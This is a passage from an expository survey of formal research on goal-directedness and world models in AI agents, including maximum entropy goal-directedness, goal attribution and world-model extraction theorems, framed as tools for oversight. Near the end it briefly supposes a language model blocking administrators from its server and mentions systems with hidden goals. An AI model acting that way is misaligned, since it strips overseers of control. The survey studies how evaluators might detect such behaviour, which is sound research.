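Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow from how the designers built the system. This is a fair answer for the reward. An engineer who rewards a recommender for each click knows that the reward depends on clicks, because she wrote that rule. But she has no comparable knowledge of a user's opinions, and she doesn't even have a list of variables for the inside of a trained network, which is the problem that finite factored sets address. Other theorems derive a causal model from an agent's competent behaviour, but they too start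 with a list of variables that someone has chosen.

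## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

The adaptation test from *Discovering Agents* gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires changing the system's surroundings. A graded measure that didn't require such changes would be easier to use. Most attempts at one start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that this is justified when it helps people predict what the thing will do.

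*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that the system is optimising that function predicts the decision better than chance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and steps to one side. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An observer who suspects that the mouse is after the cheese still doesn't know how good it is at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole set of predictions, one for each level of expected utility the mouse could reach. Each prediction is the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most random policy, that reaches that level, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except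 how well it does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the score of the best prediction in this set, $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}}\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the mouse follows, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what it observes before each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the predicted probability of what the mouse did is high. The second is the score for giving every option the same probability.

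For a single choice between two sides, every prediction in the set has the form "towards the cheese with probability $q$". If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, such a prediction scores

$$0.8\ln q+0.2\ln(1-q)+\ln 2.$$

This is highest at $q=0.8$, where it equals −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and one that picks a side at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it also scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time and knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict its turn. So MEG can distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating a fixed movement, provided the utility function is about the cheese.

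In longer problems the best predictions are *soft-optimal* policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. $Q$ is roughly the utility that the action leads to, and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. The policy is random when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches the optimal one as $\beta$ grows. A computer can find the best $\beta$ by gradual adjustment. It doesn't need a causal diagram, but it must run different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. If the utility function is unknown, the observer picks some target variables and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables.

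### What the propositions establish

MacDermott and colleagues prove that changing the zero or the unit of the utility function, both of which are arbitrary, doesn't change the score. An earlier method from inverse reinforcement learning lacks this property. Doubling both utilities, to +2 and −2, would move its prediction score for a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. The proof also covers multiplying the utility function by a negative number, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the score for anyone who dislikes this.

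They also prove that

$$0\le \mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)\le\sum_D\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|.$$

Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is uniquely optimal or uniquely worst. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one binary choice to 6.9 for ten, so the score is an amount of evidence, not a percentage. The score is also zero, by a third proposition, for any utility that the decisions cannot affect.

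All three proofs are short. The random policy is always in the set of predictions, so the best prediction never does worse than chance. If every policy earns the same utility, the random policy is the only one in the set. These results show that the measure has sensible properties, but they add little to its definition.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals". If some intermediate variables $S$ d-separate the decisions from a later target $T$, the decisions are at least as goal-directed towards $S$ as towards $T$. The proof gives each value of $S$ the average utility that follows from it, which leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. An agent directed at next week's outcomes must therefore also appear directed at tomorrow's, so an evaluator who suspects a distant goal can test for it without waiting for next week's outcomes. This requires the variables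 for tomorrow to cover every route from the decisions to those outcomes, including anything the system has stored. The evaluator also can't tell whether tomorrow's state is the system's ultimate goal or only a means to a later one.

### The gridworld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner. It gets +10 for reaching the top right corner, −10 for stepping on one of the cliff squares between the two corners, and −1 for stepping on any other square. With probability 0.3, a wind pushes the agent an extra square up.

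In one experiment they made the goal easier by adding squares to it, and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any utility over squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly at the end. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

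The top row shows that a low score may just mean that the search failed. The true reward is itself a utility over squares, so a perfect search would have found at least 37.8. The actual search used a small neural network and reached 34.3 on average. MacDermott and colleagues say that in general their algorithm gives only a lower bound.

The other experiment mixed random actions into the optimal policy. With one action in ten random, the environment's reward scored 2.4, while the best utility function the search found scored 26.1. With half the actions random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The score for the environment's reward probably drops so steeply because the soft-optimal model assumes that mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose little, whereas these policies made both equally often.

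Nobody has shown that the calculation is feasible for a large system, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that it may not be. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. The adaptation test has an advantage here because it involves changing the environment on purpose.

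### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a utility function together with a planner that usually picks the best action for it. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes's rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

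where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities of the observed outputs, averaged over all agents and over all devices. In the most general version, a description of $\ell$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short descriptions count for more.

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism ("heat when it is cold") and its goal ("keep it near 19 degrees") take about equally long to describe. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers that makes up the network. This result conflicts with the adaptation test, which generally does not count a frozen policy as an agent.

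Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the square in front and to their own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the method can recognise agents that take inefficient routes.

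On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method strongly favoured the agent description if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and the device description if the observer did not. The same moves can therefore be classed as an agent's or a device's depending on the observer's assumptions, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the definition relative. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave "device" a probability of 92 per cent, although both descriptions predicted the moves slightly worse than blind guessing would have. MEG avoids this kind of result by comparing the goal's predictions with chance.

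Another difficulty is that, in the general version, a sufficiently rich language for devices can express a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agent descriptions incur no penalty for planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty on the length of utility functions to compensate. They do not derive the factor of two, and a different factor could reclassify borderline systems.

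### Attributing goals and beliefs together

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which attributions of goals and beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour, rather than trying to measure anything. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An attribution takes the form of a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces a success signal that the system cannot see. The teleo-environment therefore combines the beliefs and goal attributed to the system. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

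*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor and colleagues, 2025) proves that every system has a permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, such as one with an environment in which the system succeeds whatever it does. The paper also proves that a system's behaviour can be the only optimal policy under some attribution if and only if the system is deterministic. A mechanical toy that repeats one movement therefore has a non-trivial goal under some attribution, so consistency with a goal is not enough to separate agents from everything else.

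McGregor and colleagues' most interesting theorem concerns how attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a spy must get a note to a colleague who always checks the same hiding place, which is A with probability 60 per cent and B with probability 40 per cent. She can leave one note a day and never learns whether he found it. Her best plan is to use A today and B tomorrow. She learns nothing overnight, so by Bayes's rule A is still the more likely place on the second day. Choosing B then makes sense if she assumes that the first note failed, because if it succeeded, nothing she does now matters. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, in which the attributed belief is updated on the evidence and on the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. They prove that this way of updating is always permissible for agents without limits on memory. They can also rewrite any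 attribution so that ordinary Bayesian updating works, without changing any policy's chance of success.

So even the beliefs an observer infers from behaviour depend partly on the goal, and several interpretations are equally good. McGregor and colleagues regard the lack of a unique answer as a strength, since Dennett's stance is supposed to be optional, but someone investigating an AI system would probably prefer fewer answers. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a constraint by checking whether a system's internal states can stand for beliefs about hidden facts and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs.

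### Ability and willingness in language models

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. MEG does not distinguish these, since both make behaviour look random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities for a given goal:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb E[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

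$R$ is the score on the task, and "full use" means the best score the model could get with its abilities. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then $(16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.75$. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are weak.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent, so it has to average several. There were four tasks:

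- Build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Do the same and also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- Do all of this without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They tested each ability separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then ran 10,000 simulations of the whole task using the measured error rates. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

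No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the data can't rule out full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers they were given instructions for, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

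The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with a few exceptions, on a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is decent evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. Long conversations can also make models worse, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main cause of the gap.

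The method assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. It also measures only how models pursue the goal in the prompt. Companies may have trained these models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity competently. People worried about alignment mostly want to know about goals that nobody put in the prompt, so for them a low score could be reassuring or worrying. The study excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, and the eight models tested all date from spring 2025 or earlier.

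*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) continues this work by testing a language-model agent in altered environments. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that kept the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. The researchers also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to test whether that activity contained information about the goal.

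### Is there an objective fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They test MEG on variations of the mouse example.

In the first case, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a wandering mouse counts as optimal, and that any agent is goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. The zero-influence proposition implies the opposite, because MEG is 0 here. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and it seems right that no behaviour here provides any.

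A better objection from this case, which they don't make, is that the score doesn't account for false beliefs, because MacDermott and colleagues calculate it in the real environment. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid probably wants cheese, but it also scores 0. If a delivery drone's map swaps the customer's door and the highway, the drone will appear to avoid the customer. Using the drone's own map would fix this, but an observer can't work out both goals and beliefs from behaviour alone.

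The second case replaces the mouse with a stone, which can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proposition may already cover this case. The upper bound also rules out a positive score, since a system with one option can score at most $\log 1=0$.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proposition applies. It may not apply as a statement about diagrams, because the modeller could still draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome. But the definition gives a score of 0, because all policies earn the same utility, which leaves the random policy as the only prediction in the set. The ratio of Everitt and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard suggest might handle such cases better, is undefined in all three because its denominator is zero.

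In the fourth case, two mice compete for the same cheese. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the causal graph contains a loop, and working out the best strategies can take exponentially many steps. This makes it hard to predict what the mice would do if one of them changed. It matters less for measuring what they did, because an observer can treat the second mouse's actual policy as part of the first one's environment. The graph then has no loop, and the score is well defined. A mouse that bluffs by first walking away from the cheese will look strange if the observer scores only that step, but not if the observer scores the whole sequence.

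The objection about how finely to describe a goal still applies. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. If every trial offers a hungry mouse the same cheddar, all these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. A trial with mozzarella on one side would separate two of them, but some goals would always remain indistinguishable. In the CliffWorld results with four goal squares, the agent's real reward scored 18.9 and a narrower goal scored 35.4, so choosing the highest-scoring goal would have picked the wrong one. At the extreme, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, so the twitching creature again counts as goal-directed. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the target variables, but whoever chooses those variables still decides how finely to describe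 outcomes.

How much this damages the measure depends on what "objective" means. Two observers will calculate the same MEG if they agree on the variables, the utility function and the environment, but may get different values if they choose different variables, just as the measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler. Rajcic and Søgaard say they can accept such scores as one tool among others if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, so the remaining disagreement is fairly small.

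Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights instead of its behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights could not predict which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because different weights can compute the same function, and most probes use a network's activity rather than its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching AI systems in realistic simulations, but whoever runs the simulation also has to decide what to record.

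One proposed application is to a language model that might try to block administrators from its server. An evaluator can choose "administrators have access" as the only target variable and measure whether the model's actions are directed at it. A high score would be useful, but it would not show whether the model was protecting itself, finishing a task or following an instruction it had misread, and each of those would need a different fix.

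## Does competence require a model of the world?

An evaluator who wants to know why a language model blocked its administrators has to find out both what it wanted and what it expected to happen. This would be easier if capable agents had to have accurate beliefs about their surroundings, but not everyone thinks they do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning explicit descriptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that later AI systems largely supported his view, since many of them handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model.

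Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that a competent agent does have a model of the world. Each assumes that the agent performs to a certain standard, then gives a procedure for recovering a world model from its choices.

### Adapting to interventions

The first theorem is about agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) define an agent as a map from interventions to policies, meaning that the agent is told of a change and responds with a rule for choosing. They restrict the changes to *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as fixing it at a constant, shifting it by a set amount, or flipping a yes to a no. They also allow hiding some of the agent's observations, or picking an intervention at random with known probabilities.

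The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility $U$. Suppose the agent's policy has regret at most $\delta$ under every such mixture. Then, for almost all diagrams, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model. Each probability $P'$ in that model differs from the true one by at most $\gamma(\delta)$, where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. If the agent is optimal, its policies determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences $U$, including unobserved variables. If the agent is only near-optimal, the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows.

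Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone with the causal model can compute the best policy for every intervention, and a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly worse policies.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures certain diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. By the theorem, a medical AI system that could do the same would need a similarly accurate causal model.

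### Where the choice switches

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. For example, suppose every infection is either bacterial or viral. An antibiotic cures bacterial infections and an antiviral cures viral ones, each cure is worth 1, and the agent has no information about the individual patient. An observer who knows all this wants to find $p$, the probability that a vaccinated patient's infection is bacterial.

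The observer announces a mixture of two interventions. With probability $q$, someone vaccinates the patient and leaves the infection to chance. Otherwise, someone makes the infection bacterial. The expected utilities are

$$\text{antibiotic: } qp+(1-q),\qquad \text{antiviral: } q(1-p).$$

When $q$ is small, the antibiotic is better. As the observer raises $q$, an agent that expects few bacterial infections among vaccinated patients will at some point $q^*$ switch to the antiviral. The two expected utilities are equal there, so

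$$p=1-\frac{1}{2q^*}.$$

If the agent switches at $q^*=0.625$, then $p=0.2$. The observer can repeat this for unvaccinated patients, this time mixing in an intervention that makes the infection viral. Suppose the answer is 0.6. Since 0.2 and 0.6 differ, vaccination affects the kind of infection, so the graph must have an arrow from vaccination to the kind of infection.

The observer can then work out how many patients are vaccinated. If the experiment gives 0.3 when vaccination is left alone, three quarters of patients must be vaccinated, because 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The full proof repeats these steps, starting with the direct causes of the utility and moving upstream. Richens and Everitt find this surprising because the observer learns how all the other variables are related by watching only the agent's choice.

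An imperfect agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may choose either treatment whenever their expected utilities differ by less than 0.05. Here it may therefore switch at any $q$ between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer can conclude only that $p$ lies between 0.16 and 0.24.

The observer also has to find the switching point. Richens and Everitt's algorithm does this by drawing $q$ at random many times and recording how often the agent makes each choice. They used it to recover causal models in simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

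The theorem assumes unlimited exact access to the agent's policy, but a real experimenter sees one action at a time. In September 2026 Levine listed the realistic version as an open problem. He asks how many queries, each returning a single action drawn from the policy, are enough to recover the graph and estimate every probability to within a chosen error, and how that number depends on the regret. He suggests starting with diagrams that have only two variables. Extra queries would establish what the agent does near the switching point, but they wouldn't remove the imprecision caused by its regret.

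### What the agent has to be able to do

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- Someone tells the agent which intervention is in force. The theorem also covers an agent that can work this out for itself, since it could simply ignore the announcement.
- The decision doesn't change any variable that feeds the utility. This is true of classification, because labelling a scan leaves the patient as they were, but it excludes most robotics and reinforcement learning.
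- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent's regret stays low under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including variables it can't observe.

"Almost all" diagrams means the exceptions occur only with finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average has no effect on expected utility, so it can't be detected from the agent's choices.

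The restriction on decisions is probably not essential. Richens and Everitt expected that it only simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that do change the environment.

The last assumption is much more demanding. An agent that responds well to every possible change in every variable already has the answers to many causal questions, so recovering a causal model from it is less surprising than it first seems. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model, but they don't prove how much less complete it would be.

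The theorem does have a consequence that goes beyond its assumptions. Some kinds of robustness can't be learned from some data, however clever the training method. Suppose a diagnostic system learns from records in which flu and fever occur together. The records fit equally well with flu causing fever and with fever causing flu. A hospital then gives all its patients a drug that suppresses fever. If flu causes fever, flu stays as common as before, but if fever causes flu, flu becomes rarer. A system that copes with every such change must have the direction of causation right, and correlations in the records generally can't reveal it. Data from the hospital using the drug could help, so the system need not have learned everything beforehand. A hospital manager who has never seen a causal diagram could ask whether a system trained on these records will still work next year.

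### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent's actions now change the state of the world. The environment has a finite set of states, and each *transition probability* is the chance that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities stay constant, that the agent sees the state fully, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other.

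A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far as inputs. The simplest goals are to reach some state, or take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and the number of sub-goals in the chain is the *goal depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

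An agent has *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would repair the machine half the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must repair it at least 40 per cent of the time.

For any $n>1$, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, then

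$$\text{error}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.3, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent never does worse than the best policy on goals of depth 101. If the agent succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound rises to about 0.2, but increasing the depth to 1,001 brings it back to 0.065. For agents with a low failure rate $\delta$, the error shrinks faster with depth $n$, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term in $1/n$.

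Even an agent that usually fails must imply an accurate model of the world, because some goals offer a choice between a good option and a nearly hopeless one. When the goals are long, the gap between the options becomes so large that even a low standard of competence requires the agent to pick the right one.

The error bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the same flawless agent at depth 101 gives a bound of 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn about such transitions at all. This is unfortunate for safety, because many accidents people worry about are rare.

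The two theorems also differ in the knowledge they require of an agent. If a robot knows how likely each combination of room temperature and thermometer reading is after each of its actions, it can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to adapt if someone tampered with the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

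### The extraction algorithm

To estimate one transition probability, the algorithm gives the agent a goal in which its first action works as a bet. Suppose a robot's gripper drops a cup with probability 0.3 on each attempt to pick it up, and the goal requires ten attempts. Before making them, the robot must press either a left button, which commits it to dropping the cup at most $k$ times, or a right button, which commits it to more than $k$ drops.

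In ten attempts, the chance of at most two drops is 38 per cent and of at most three is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses the right button for $k=2$ and the left button for $k=3$. The algorithm raises $k$ until the agent switches, subtracts a half from that $k$ and divides by the number of attempts. Here the estimate is $(3-0.5)/10 = 0.25$. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at $k=30$ and the estimate is 0.295. Each attempt requires returning to the starting state and trying again, so a goal with $N$ attempts has depth $2N+1$.

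The algorithm doesn't need access to the agent's internals, and it works the same way for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. But it has to be run for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that makes 2,000 combinations. If 30 yes-or-no features described the state, there would be over a billion states and more than a billion billion combinations for each action. Richens and colleagues say future work should look for more scalable algorithms.

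An agent can't place a bet when it must achieve its goal with its very next action, because the same action would have to both place the bet and settle it. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't bound any transition probability from the behavior of an agent that is perfect at such one-step goals but has no competence at longer ones. They consider a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is perfect for one-step goals in this world, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's behavior can't rule out any value. A one-step agent does need to know which action is more likely to work, but that is much less than it would need to know to simulate the world.

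### Experiments and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities for two maximum goal depths.

| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 600 |
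|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities fairly well. The mean error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. This is encouraging because real agents will also fail completely at some goals.

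But these agents were model-based. Each had learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it, although the algorithm had no access to the table. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find a model in an agent built to have one, which is easier than finding one in an agent that wasn't. Longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because those agents' models were poor and longer goals only revealed the same mistakes more precisely.

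Recovering the mistakes in an agent's model could help an overseer. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem has a second version, in which the agent pursues goals well according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The algorithm then returns the agent's model, so for a delivery drone with a mislabelled map, it would return the mislabelled map. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to argue that agents need one.

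Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. Consider a bet that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one side and 20 per cent on the other. An agent that picks the wrong side a fraction $w$ of the time loses $0.75w$ of the best success rate. So if it loses only 3 per cent, it must be picking the wrong side at most 4 per cent of the time. Applied to bets like the gripper's, the argument bounds the mean error by

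$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},\quad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $\bar\delta$ is the average regret as a share of the best success rate, and $\gamma$ is a cutoff between 0 and ½ that separates clear bets from close ones. With $\gamma=0.3$, 400 attempts and an average regret of 3 per cent, the first two terms come to 0.10 and 0.04. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, because an agent with a low average regret can still do very badly on the few goals that test a particular transition.

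Nayebi also proves that even a perfect agent's policy doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients, they might cure the same half or opposite halves. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but only in the second would a patient who recovered on the drug have stayed ill on the placebo. Some proposed definitions of harm and blame depend on comparisons like this, so a world model extracted from the policy may not be enough to apply them.

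Nayebi's paper describes three other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues, and Cifuentes, as limited to fully observed environments or goals.

### When nobody knows the goal

Planning starts from a world model and a goal and works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and works out the goal. Richens and colleagues observe that their algorithm covers the third case, working out the world model from a policy and a goal. When only the policy is known, as with the drone that landed on a highway, Levine reports that behaviour can't determine both the goal and the world model, even in principle, without further assumptions.

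In the example of the two treatments, an agent that switched at $q^*=0.625$ seemed to put the chance of a bacterial infection after vaccination at 0.2. That assumes all cures are worth the same to the agent. An agent that values curing a viral infection twice as much as curing a bacterial one, and puts the chance at 0.47, switches at the same point.

The observer could learn more by announcing that the infection will be bacterial with probability $q$ and viral otherwise, so that the agent's medical beliefs no longer matter. The agent that values cures equally now switches treatments at $q = 1/2$, and the other at $q = 2/3$. But this works only if the agents believe the announcement. An agent that values cures equally, but suspects that one in four of the supposedly bacterial infections will turn out viral, also switches at $q = 2/3$. The observer therefore has to assume something about what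 the agent believes to find out what it wants.

Both theorems avoid this problem by assumption. In the 2024 theorem the observer knows the utility, and in the 2025 theorem the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. Someone investigating a possibly misaligned system can't assume either. If the robot with the gripper has its own reason to prefer the left button, it will switch too early, and the algorithm will underestimate how often it drops cups. The language models in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests often didn't use their full abilities, so even a system without hidden goals may lack the competence that the theorems require.

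Richens and colleagues present their result as a way to extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent. Overseers could then use that model to check the agent's plans, which would be valuable when the agent understands its surroundings better than they do. The method would work best on agents that already follow instructions, though those agents can also be dangerous if their instructions are bad or their world model is wrong.

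### Is the model inside the agent?

Neither theorem establishes that an agent stores a model or consults one. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem perfectly, and the algorithm would recover every transition probability from it, although the table contains none of them. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show what the agent uses one for, such as planning.

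Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still hold that intelligent machines don't need to represent the world explicitly. But he would have to give up the hope that doing without an explicit representation makes learning easier. Anyone with the policy can compute the transition probabilities, so learning the policy requires at least as much information about the environment as learning the model. If some part of the world is too complicated or unpredictable for anyone to model, no training method can guarantee an agent that handles long goals there without learning more as it acts. This limit applies whether or not the agent's knowledge is stored as an explicit model.

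Finding out what a system stores requires examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and others, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the network used what it stored. But the evidence concerns the current state of the board, while the world models in the 2025 theorem describe how states change.

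Nayebi's work comes closer to a theorem about the inside of an agent. When the agent can't see the full state, the extraction argument fails, because different hidden worlds can look identical on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi proves that if an agent has low average regret on a set of prediction tests, its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on those tests. For example, a robot facing one of two identical doors must remember which corridor it came through if that affects what is behind the door. The result doesn't specify how the memory records the difference, and it covers only distinctions that the tests check.

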